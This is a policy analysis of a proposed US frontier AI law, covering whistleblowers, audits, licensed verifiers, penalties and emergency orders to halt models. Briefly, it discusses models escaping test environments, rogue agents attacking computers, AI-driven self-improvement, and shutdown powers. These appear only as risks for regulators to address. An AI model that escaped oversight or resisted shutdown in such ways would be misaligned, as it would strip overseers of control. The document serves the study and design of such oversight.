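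The June draft didn't protect workers who went to the press, and it may not have covered dangers that break no law. DLA Piper notes that the draft defined an "AI violation" as a violation of federal law or regulations. The draft also protected other disclosures of the kinds listed in the civil service whistleblower law, which include substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, but it isn't clear how those categories, written for federal employees, would apply at a private lab. The drafters should have listed such dangers in the text.

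The July bill has no whistleblower section. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes it for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that employees could report critical safety incidents through the public's channel, but the bill wouldn't protect them if they lost their jobs for doing so. Both criticisms are fair. An employee could use that channel to report stolen weights but not a skipped biology test, which isn't a critical safety incident even if it violates the framework.

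The whistleblower protection was already in a separate bill, Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which the June draft had incorporated. Sen. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a Senate version. The separate bill is clearer than the June draft about legal but dangerous conduct. It covers security flaws that could let outsiders steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending in early November.

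Published accounts of the November outline describe changes on state law, incident reports and self-improving AI, but none mentions restoring the whistleblower section. Whistleblower protections are still part of the wider negotiation. Broadband Breakfast listed them, along with audits and incident reporting, among the things the technology industry might accept in exchange for limits on state laws. Anthropic's draft bill already includes whistleblower protections. If the rewritten FRONTIER Act leaves them out, employees will depend on a separate bill that must be reintroduced in the new Congress, and on state laws such as California's.

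## Having outsiders check the developer: audits and licensed verifiers

Outsiders can't tell from a published framework alone whether the company follows it or whether following it would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. The July bill assigns the first question to an auditor and the second to a licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

### Compliance and adequacy

The lab in the earlier example set its biology threshold at 90%. If it tests a new model as promised and finds that 70% of novices can plan a dangerous experiment with the model's help, its plan allows it to release the model without extra safeguards. A compliance auditor would find nothing wrong, but an IVO should object because the plan is inadequate even when the lab follows it perfectly.

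| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Large and very large developers | Very large developers only |
| Main question | Did the company substantially follow its framework? | Do its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Who does it | Any competent third party without financial ties to the company | A licensed IVO |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
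| Protection from lawsuits | None | Almost complete |

In the June draft, one licensed IVO did both jobs for each large developer, according to the June summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The split lets ordinary audits begin before the government has licensed anyone. But a middle-tier lab could keep its 90% threshold for years unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements ruled it out.

The bill also doesn't fully separate the IVO's work from the auditor's. A very large developer must tell the government what its IVO concluded about "conformance with its frontier AI framework", although conformance isn't on the bill's list of what an IVO assesses. The IVO would probably repeat some of the auditor's work. The sponsors could let it rely on the audit instead.

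The auditor needs experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring a few specialists. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. In its report, the auditor explains any material departures from the framework and examines whether the executives responsible for it have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

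The bill sets a deadline for hiring the auditor but none for finishing the audit. The first hiring deadline falls on the day the first framework is due, when there is hardly any compliance to check. Oddly, the U.S. House of Representatives text gives the Attorney General, who would sue over violations, only the redacted audit report, even though the Attorney General can get the full version of IVO reports.

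*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) found that such reviews can increase compliance and reassure outsiders but also create security risks. The July bill lets companies manage those risks by requiring auditors to work on site and restricting copying and note-taking. Restrictions on an IVO must be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the IVO's report must describe any material limits on its access. The drafters should apply the same conditions to restrictions on auditors, who could otherwise have trouble documenting what they find.

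The audits in Illinois's SB 315 resemble the July bill's compliance audit and don't require a licensed auditor. Virginia has assigned its study of IVOs to its Joint Commission on Technology and Science, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In Utah, state Rep. Doug Fiefia said lawmakers were considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors, Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

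### Getting and keeping a license

An organization applying to become an IVO submits a plan to the Under Secretary that describes its tests and metrics, its staff's qualifications, how it will recommend fixes and check them, and how it will keep up with new technology. Panels of experts on particular dangers can advise the Under Secretary on the application.

The Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. No plan can literally ensure this, because an IVO can only recommend changes and the developer decides whether to make them. The bill should instead require the Under Secretary to find that the plan would let the IVO reliably judge the models.

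An applicant must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. The bill doesn't define independence, but it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest, funding sources and self-audits of staff and leadership. Most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a lab or taken money from one, so a very strict rule would exclude nearly everyone with experience. A more realistic rule would require staff to sell their shares in AI companies and wait a year or two before assessing a former employer.

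An IVO can subcontract parts of its work, for example by hiring a biosecurity laboratory to test a model's knowledge of pathogens. The IVO stays responsible for the whole assessment, and the subcontractor must follow the same rules on qualifications, conflicts and confidentiality.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if the IVO's plan was materially misleading, if the IVO departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence, or if its methods became obsolete. There are also grounds for revocation if the IVO fails to meet its other obligations under the bill's verification section, or if models it has verified fail.

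### One assessment cycle

Suppose an IVO finds that a model's filter for dangerous biology questions works in English but often fails in less common languages. It recommends that the company retrain the filter. If it delivers its report on March 1, the rest of the cycle goes like this:

- **March 1 (day 0):** The Under Secretary and the company receive the report at the same time, so the company can't delay bad news.
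- **March 15 (day 14):** By now the company must describe to the IVO what it has done or intends to do. It promises a new filter by June.
- **March 22 (day 21):** The IVO has seven days after receiving that description to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. It answers that the company should also restrict access to the model until the new filter is ready.
- **March 31 (day 30):** The company sends the government a post-assessment report with the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary of the original report and a redacted copy.

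The public therefore learns about the broken filter but might not learn that the IVO thinks the company's fix is inadequate, because the company doesn't have to publish the opinion. Adding the opinion to the public report would be an easy improvement.

The bill also leaves unclear whether the company has to fix the problems an IVO finds. It penalizes a company that refuses to hire an IVO, give it access or answer its report, but no provision directly requires the company to carry out the IVO's recommendations. One sentence mentions "corrective action obligations", and the Under Secretary must write rules on circumstances "mandating corrective action or loss of license". A court might decide that these words allow binding orders to fix a problem, or that they only concern the IVO's own license.

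Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and championed the IVO model, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. That seems right, and the bill could require a company to carry out each recommendation by a fixed date unless it persuades the Under Secretary that another measure would work as well.

If an IVO decides on April 10 that new information has invalidated the favorable finding in its March report, it has until April 17 to send a supplemental report to the company and the Under Secretary. The company then has seven days to respond to the IVO, and the IVO has seven more to give an opinion. The government must have both the response and the opinion within 21 days of the company receiving the report, or by May 8 if the report arrives on April 17. The publication rule covers only regular reports, so people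 could still be reading the March report in September, when the next one is due.

The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to verify earlier findings, check on promised fixes, or respond to a significant change in risk or a critical safety incident. Because assessments cover internal use, the Under Secretary could have ordered one after the Hugging Face break-in, even though OpenAI had not released the main model. The wording seems to let the Under Secretary order the extra assessment from a different IVO, which would give the government a second opinion. The bill doesn't specify who would pay for the extra assessment.

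### When benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk

The IVO must judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

Suppose an IVO estimates that a model will bring $20 billion in benefits over the next year, but worries that it could help someone cause a pandemic that kills a million people. Federal agencies typically value preventing a death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million each, a million deaths would count as a loss of $10 trillion.

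To estimate the probability, the IVO guesses that 20 people will seek help with such an attack during the year, that the safeguards will fail to stop one in ten of them, and that one in 2,000 of those who get help will succeed:

20 × 1/10 × 1/2,000 = 1/1,000

The expected loss is a thousandth of $10 trillion, or $10 billion. This is less than the $20 billion benefit, so the model passes.

If each of the three guesses should have been twice as high, the probability is eight times as high, the expected loss rises to $80 billion, and the model fails. If each should have been half as high, the expected loss is $1.25 billion. A test with 100 volunteers can give some idea of how much a model helps novices, but not of how many people want to start a pandemic or how many of them would succeed.

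The benefits are also hard to measure. The $20 billion could mean the company's revenue or the total value to users, which may be much larger. The bill also doesn't specify whether to compare a model with its predecessor, its rivals or no model at all. If customers could get $15 billion of the $20 billion from the company's previous model, the new one adds only $5 billion, less than the expected loss. The company could reply that the old model also carries some of the risk.

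Even with perfect measurements, the standard would allow too much risk. A model worth $200 billion a year could pass with almost a 2% chance each year of killing a million people. And a company whose model already passed wouldn't have to add a $50 million safeguard that halved the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $5 billion in expected losses in the first example.

A better standard would combine a maximum level of risk with a duty to take reasonable precautions. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim for less than one accident that damages a reactor core per 10,000 years of operation, regardless of how much electricity the reactor produces. AI risk would still be difficult to estimate, but a company could no longer use large commercial benefits to justify a large chance of disaster.

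Fathom defends the bill by arguing that it sets one public standard without fixing a single testing method in law. This flexibility is useful for tests, which soon go out of date, but less useful for questions like how to value a life or which benefits count, since two IVOs could reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. He suggested borrowing from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

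The Under Secretary has to write minimum requirements for assessments and could use them to settle some of these questions. The requirements should also address how confident an IVO needs to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes "assurance levels" that range from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Under the July bill, an IVO could call a model acceptable without indicating how thoroughly it had looked for deception.

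### The developer chooses and pays

The energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Verifiers of AI developers would face similar pressure to please their clients. If an independent verification organization (IVO) has three clients that each pay $20 million a year, offending one could cost it a third of its revenue.

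The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the bill makes good use of specialists' expertise and competitive incentives. Competition encourages firms to improve whatever their customers value, and an IVO's customers are developers. A developer may prefer a thorough IVO to help its reputation or a lenient one to speed up its next release.

An experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, suggests how to reduce the problem. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, with one that assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so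 it doesn't show how much each one helped.

The extra assessments that the Under Secretary can order under the July bill are similar to the rechecks, but the bill doesn't include the central fund or the assignments. With perhaps six very large developers, both would be easy to run. The Under Secretary could collect a fee from each company, assign it an IVO for a few years and then switch it to a different one. Random assignment would have to allow for special expertise, but an official could still choose among qualified firms.

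The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* presents this as a lesson from finance. The report could help Congress notice a problem, but Congress would need to pass another law to fix it.

### Finding enough verifiers

In a June critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the proposal depended on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet. It expected both to take several years to develop. The July bill would need much the same methods and assessors.

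Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, also doubts that private testers can replace the government. He argues that they lack the capacity and the security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The lack of clearances is a serious problem for tests involving nuclear weapons or secret cyber techniques, since an IVO might not know which answers are dangerous. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI evaluation office, could arrange the classified tests and share the results with cleared IVO staff.

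The number of verifiers may be easier to deal with. If a thorough assessment takes 20 full-time specialists, assessing six companies would take 120. Subcontracting would let IVOs share the rarest experts. The June draft would have required more specialists because it covered every large developer. Still, labs can afford to outbid IVOs for these specialists.

A voluntary accord is already testing the supply of auditors. In September, six companies agreed to safety policies with several layers of controls and audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. If several of them have trouble finding a suitable firm, Congress should consider that before setting deadlines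 for IVOs.

The July bill deals with the shortage by delaying the requirement. Companies must hire an IVO within a year of the date the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due that December. If the first such license came on July 1, 2028, companies would have until July 1, 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until January 2030. If nobody earned a license, the requirement would never take effect. The June draft would have required companies to hire an IVO within a year of enactment.

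The wording can also start the countdown too early. One IVO with room for a single client would start it for all six companies, and five might then break the law because they couldn't find a verifier. A better trigger would be enough licensed capacity for every covered company. If that capacity didn't exist within 18 months, CAISI could do the first assessments itself.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports the July bill but wants the bill's sponsors to clarify some auditing provisions and keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases. If the federal law displaced Illinois's audit requirement immediately, large developers could go without any mandatory outside check for at least a year.

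Some newer bills rely less on private verifiers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft SAFE AI Act that would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. This avoids the conflict over who pays, but the government would have to compete for the same scarce specialists, and most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to begin. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would keep IVOs but require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

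### Immunity and the threat of losing a license

Under the July bill, a licensed IVO is immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed, even if it approved the model carelessly. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines.

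If an IVO skipped a security test and the model later did $5 billion in damage to hospital computers, the hospitals couldn't recover any of it from the IVO. Even if the IVO had skipped the test deliberately, it wouldn't be liable, because the exception doesn't cover property damage.

There is a good argument for some protection, because a firm with $60 million in yearly revenue couldn't pay for a billion-dollar disaster and insurers might refuse to cover it, so few firms would enter the business. But Congress could cap liability instead of removing it. For example, a careless IVO might owe up to five times the yearly fee it charges the client, and every IVO would have to carry insurance for that amount. The insurer would then have a reason to check the IVO's work.

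Supporters can answer that an IVO would be careful for fear of losing its license. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if models that the IVO verified fail to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. To keep it, the IVO must show that it identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure came from the developer's refusal to carry them out rather than from any deficiency in the IVO's own work.

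This could discourage honesty. Suppose an IVO discovers in April that it overlooked a flaw in March. It must file a supplemental report, but doing so would reveal a deficiency in its March assessment, and it might lose its license. The bill should protect an IVO that promptly corrects an honest mistake. The threat of losing a license could also lead IVOs to list every imaginable weakness so that they could later claim to have identified whatever went wrong. That would make the serious warnings harder to find.

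Revocation is also a hard threat to carry out in a small market. If there were only two IVOs, closing one could leave three developers without a verifier. The accounting industry had a similar problem after Arthur Andersen's collapse reduced the five largest firms to four. In 2005 federal prosecutors made a deal with KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, probably in part because they didn't want to lose another large firm. The Under Secretary could more credibly threaten fines, temporary suspensions and limits on new clients.

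### Auditing AI that helps build new AI

According to Lau and colleagues, the November outline would require audits of recursive self-improvement. For these audits, auditors would have to examine how a company builds models as well as what the finished models can do.

Some of this is fairly ordinary audit work. Suppose a company claims that a person approves every large training run that its AI agents propose. An auditor could sample 200 runs from the past year and check each for an approval. If 30 had none, the claim would be false for 15% of the sample. The auditor could also check whether approvers had enough time to understand each run. Someone who approved 40 runs in ten minutes was probably not supervising them meaningfully.

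Judging whether the company's limits are adequate is much harder. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, metrics for recursive self-improvement don't exist yet. The share of code that AI writes is easy to measure, but a company could have AI write nearly all its code while people still chose every experiment. An audit would need to cover who sets research goals, how much computing power AI agents can use without permission, and how quickly new models improve.

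Auditors also need a limit to compare their results with. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI set limits on how fast capabilities grow and require specified levels of human oversight, while the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor could report that agents now run most of a lab's research, and the company might not have to change anything.

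Timing matters more in these audits than in others because a lab could automate much of its research between two yearly visits. The drafters could require a company to file a report whenever it gives its AI agents substantially more computing power or removes a human approval step, and have the auditor check those reports later.

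## Enforcing the law and stopping a dangerous model

Auditors and IVOs can report problems but can't punish anyone. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes the rules and receives the reports, federal and state attorneys general sue companies that break the law, and the Secretary of Commerce can order a company to stop using a model.

### The new office

The June draft would have relied on CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute that name in June 2025, but Congress has never formally authorized it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would have formally authorized CAISI, authorized $100 million a year for 2027 through 2029, and let it pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal scale, which has a maximum a little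 below $200,000.

The July bill never mentions CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions and provides no funding, special pay or organization for the office. The Secretary alone would choose this Under Secretary, whereas the President appoints the other Under Secretaries of Commerce and the Senate confirms them.

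The FRONTIER Act doesn't give a dollar figure for the new office, but Congress could fund the office without changing the act. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress still has to provide the money in a yearly appropriations law. In 2024 it set aside up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, a tenth of what the June draft would have authorized for CAISI each year. But the new office would need a steady budget. Sixty people at $300,000 each, including benefits and equipment, would cost $18 million a year, and the bill's registration fees only cover the registry.

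The special pay is harder to do without, because the office would compete with AI labs for staff. CAISI already has trouble keeping people. The same essay mentions the recent departures of Chris Fall and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and expresses doubt that a new office would do better.

CAISI might still get its own law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan split the June draft into several bills, and that those sent to the House Science Committee cleared it in July. One of them, H.R. 9363, seems to be the CAISI bill. Its text (House Science Committee, 2026) gives Commerce three months to appoint a director for a "Center" whose duties include evaluating and improving security measures. If Congress passed both bills, Commerce would have two AI offices. The sponsors should then specify that CAISI tests models and the Under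 Secretary regulates companies, so that the two don't compete for the same few experts.

An independent commission whose members the President can't easily fire is now a much weaker option for drafters worried about political pressure. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld President Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission by 6 votes to 3, as Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court rules 6-3 for presidential removal of independent agency commissioner* (2026) reported. The Court found the law restricting the President's power to remove commissioners unconstitutional.

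Congress can still make an office hard to abolish by writing its duties into law. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* gives the example of an office without that protection, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which an executive order set up in 2022 to investigate major hacks. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation. Senate confirmation would add some independence, but it can take many months, so the bill would need to let an acting official start the work.

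The Under Secretary would also have weak powers to investigate. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticizes the bill for providing no subpoenas or document demands, unlike the law for the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. That criticism is a little too harsh for the top tier, where the Under Secretary can demand an IVO's full report and supporting materials, or order an extra assessment. But for a smaller developer, the Under Secretary would mostly have to rely on what the company submitted. If the company reported a theft of weights in three sentences, nobody could make it hand over the access logs without going to court. Subpoena power would let the Under Secretary demand them.

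### Writing the rules in 180 days

The Under Secretary has 180 days from enactment to finish three sets of rules and open confidential channels for reports on incidents and catastrophic risk. The White House's regulatory review office can take up to 90 days to review an important rule before an agency proposes it, and up to 90 more before the agency makes it final. If each review took only 30 days and the public had 60 days to comment, those steps would take 120 days. That would leave 60 days for the Secretary to appoint the Under Secretary and for the Under Secretary to hire staff, draft the rules and respond to comments. If each review took the full 90 days, the reviews and comment period alone would take 240 days.

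An agency that misses such a deadline faces no automatic consequence. Someone with a legal stake can ask a court to order the agency to act, but the lawsuit may take longer than finishing the rule. A more realistic law would allow a year for final rules and let the Under Secretary issue temporary ones in the meantime.

The rules may also settle less than the sponsors hope. Since 2024, federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If the Under Secretary decided that "loss of control" included any escape from a test environment, a company could ask a judge to read the words differently. Congress could prevent many of these disputes by expressly authorizing the Under Secretary to define the bill's undefined terms.

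### Civil penalties

A developer that violates the transparency and reporting section owes up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The same maximum applies to very large developers that break their duties under the verification section. A 90-day violation therefore costs at most $90 million. That is about 5% of average annual revenue for a company that earned $5 billion over three years, roughly the minimum for the top tier, and about 0.02% for Alphabet.

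Suppose a lab's framework requires a safety test that would delay a new model by 90 days, and the model would earn $10 million a day. If the lab skips the test, it gains $900 million in revenue and risks a $90 million penalty. If the model's running costs were low, the violation would be profitable even if the lab were certain to be punished. A court could order the lab to follow its framework, but only after the government had found out and sued.

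The EU's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% would be about $12 billion. Congress could set the maximum at $1 million a day or a share of revenue, whichever is greater. The bill should also list what judges should consider when choosing an amount below the maximum, such as the danger involved and whether the company reported itself.

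Existing state laws have lower maximum penalties for long violations because they don't multiply the penalty by the number of days. The last column below applies if a state treats the 90 days as one violation.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Maximum for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million |
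| July bill, ordinary violation | $1 million a day | $90 million |
| July bill, defying an emergency order | $10 million a day | $900 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary violation | $2 million a day | $180 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order | $20 million a day | $1.8 billion |

The federal maximum is sometimes lower than New York's. For a single false statement that a company corrects the same day, the July bill allows a penalty of up to $1 million, while New York could seek $3 million from a repeat offender.

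### Who can sue

The Under Secretary can't impose these penalties. The U.S. Attorney General has to sue for them and can also ask a court to order the company to comply. The bill doesn't create a procedure for the Under Secretary to refer a case, though IVOs can refer violations of the verification section. It also doesn't require the Attorney General to explain a decision not to sue.

A state attorney general who opts in to receive reports under the bill can act as a backup enforcer and sue for the same penalties, usually after notifying the federal government. But if the U.S. Attorney General has already sued a company over a violation, states can't start their own cases over it until that case ends. If a state sued first, a later federal case pauses the state's case.

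Pausing a state's lawsuit when the Attorney General sues over the same violation protects companies from fighting the same case in many courts and lets the federal government keep its policy consistent. But it also lets the Attorney General protect a favored company. Suppose New York sues for $90 million, and the Attorney General then sues over the same violation and settles for $2 million. The pause ends only if the court dismisses the federal case without a binding resolution on the merits, so New York would probably lose its claim. Congress could let states object to a federal settlement and resume their cases if the federal one makes no progress for a year.

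A worse problem is that the opt-in depends on regulations the Under Secretary doesn't have to write. According to the U.S. House of Representatives text, states opt in "pursuant to" those regulations, which the Under Secretary "may" write. An Under Secretary who didn't want states involved could write none, and a company could then argue that no state had validly opted in. The sponsors should change "may" to "shall" or let states opt in by letter.

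The bill also doesn't address what happens if ten states sue over the same violation before the federal government does, or who keeps the penalty money. A court probably wouldn't let all ten collect the full penalty, but the bill should explicitly prohibit this.

### Emergency orders

A summary of the June draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists fines and court injunctions but no power for an official to order a company to stop using a model. The July bill gives that power to the Secretary of Commerce when a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

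An order can cover development, deployment, internal use or any part of these. If agents built on a model were breaking into other companies' computers, the Secretary could cut off the agents' internet access while letting customers keep using the model as a chatbot. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly works with them to evade it. It also covers modified versions of the model. By default, it extends to any model that someone bound by the order later trains substantially on the original model's outputs. It can't retrieve weights that strangers have already downloaded or stolen.

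The bill's test for an imminent catastrophic risk is looser than it sounds, because it covers any "present or impending catastrophic risk" and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A model with a small but real chance of helping cause a pandemic in five years arguably presents a catastrophic risk today. Unlike an IVO, the Secretary also doesn't have to weigh the model's benefits. A better definition would require a substantial likelihood that serious harm will occur before ordinary enforcement could prevent it.

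The process starts with a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary determination. The company must first get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the danger is too urgent. Suppose the Secretary serves an order on March 1:

- **By March 11 (day 10):** The company can request an expedited hearing.
- **By April 10 (day 40):** The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide, within 30 days of receiving the request. The Secretary has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
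- **April 15 (day 45):** The provisional order lapses at the latest.

The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in effect. If the company requested a hearing, the Secretary must decide the matter first. A company that waits until day 10 to request a hearing can therefore leave the Secretary five days to issue a final order. An earlier request shifts the deadlines, because the provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision.

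| Hearing request | Latest decision | Latest lapse | Time left for a final order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Day 32 | Day 39 | 7 days |
| Day 8 | Day 38 | Day 45 | 7 days |
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 45 | 5 days |
| None | No hearing | Day 45 | About 35 days, starting after day 10 |

Five days is enough if the Secretary's staff prepares the final order during the hearing, but it leaves little room for error. If the Secretary decided on day 46, the provisional order would already have lapsed, and the bill allows a second one only if the facts have materially changed. The company could then restart a model that was just as dangerous as before. A drafter could keep the provisional order in force until seven days after the decision and let the company go to court if the Secretary missed the 30-day deadline.

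A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, so a model could stay off for years. But the Secretary must lift the order once the company meets its conditions or the imminent risk has passed. If someone requests that the order be lifted, the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

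Congress gets a copy of every order within three days. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones, so customers might not learn for six weeks why a service had stopped. A short public notice would be reasonable unless it would reveal how to exploit the danger.

### What the courts can do

A company generally can't challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary issues a final one. The only exception is for claims that the section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the bill, violates the Constitution. If a model earned $12 billion a year, a full suspension for 45 days would cost the company about $1.5 billion in revenue before a judge could consider whether the evidence was good enough. The bill provides no compensation for a mistaken order.

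Supporters can answer that courts have long let the government act first in an emergency and hold a hearing afterwards, as when inspectors seize spoiled food. A judge who suspended the order for two weeks while learning the facts could allow the disaster it was meant to prevent. But the hearing officer works for the Secretary, who has already decided that the model is dangerous. The bill could let a judge lift a provisional order if the Secretary has no plausible evidence, which would guard against abuse without requiring a full trial.

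Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can hear a challenge to a final order. It must set a schedule within 10 days of the lawsuit's filing, and the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The judge can overturn the order if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Under that standard, the judge checks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave a reasonable explanation, but does not independently decide whether the model is dangerous.

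Anyone bound by an order who violates it owes up to $10 million per violation per day. That alone might not deter Alphabet, which earns about $1.1 billion a day. Criminal liability is the stronger deterrent, because someone who willfully violates an order, or directs others to, faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Attorney General can also get a court order requiring compliance without proving that the violation would cause irreparable harm.

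### How the Secretary would find out

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that this is the only mandatory referral, and it covers perhaps five companies. The Under Secretary must review an incident report from a smaller developer but need not forward it to the Secretary, who has no duty to respond to any warning. The bill should require the Under Secretary to forward credible warnings immediately and the Secretary to record a decision on each one.

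Even a good warning system would often be too late to stop a fast incident. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in only afterwards, when a report could at most have led to an order not to use the model that way again.

For this reason the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, unlike the July bill, would require companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security would write the rules within 90 days. But the Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in either. The FRONTIER Act could adopt the shutdown requirement, extend it to internal models and make companies practice shutdowns.

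### The clause that excludes other agencies

The July bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block any other action of this kind. Another law could authorize such action only if it expressly referred to this section of the bill, so the shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act would need such a reference.

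The best argument for the clause is that the safeguards would mean little without it, because an official who didn't want to hold a hearing or meet the 90-day deadline could stop the model under a broad national security law instead. With the clause, companies would also know whose orders to follow in a crisis, and the Pentagon couldn't use a vague warning about catastrophe to take control of a lab.

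The best argument against the clause is that nobody can predict which agency will need to act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that responding to a rogue model would also involve the FBI and the government's cyber defenders, and that Commerce has little experience with such emergencies. The clause applies to any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model. If the FBI seized servers to stop a model from attacking hospitals, the developer could claim that the seizure was illegal because Commerce hadn't issued an order.

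The clause also makes the response depend on one person. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. Whatever the investigation finds, a Secretary could have a financial reason to leave a model running, and the clause would prevent other officials from stepping in. The President could order the Secretary to act or appoint a new one, but either would take time.

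The wording also gives officials an incentive to understate the danger. It restricts other agencies only when imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of their reason for acting. An agency with authority over deceptive products could still act against a model for misleading consumers, but not because the model is about to cause a disaster.

A narrower clause could let law enforcement, cyber defenders and the military shut off a model for up to 72 hours to stop an attack in progress. After that, only a Commerce order could keep it off. This would preserve most of the protection for companies while giving the government time to respond.

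### Voluntary reviews

The Trump administration has so far chosen a lighter approach. According to ArentFox Schiff, an executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models and asked companies for early access to those models. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* reports that the order also directed the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies to set up a clearinghouse where AI developers and infrastructure operators can work together to find and fix software flaws.

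This approach has three advantages. It could start without waiting for Congress, and a company may share more with an agency that won't fine it for what the agency finds. A model that is good at finding software flaws is also more useful to the government before release, when defenders still have a head start.

A company can refuse a voluntary review, or end it when the results threaten a launch. An executive order mostly directs federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. Voluntary reviews work best for companies that would have been careful anyway. They provide useful experience for building a mandatory system, but they are a poor substitute for one.

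### Evaluation before release and outright bans

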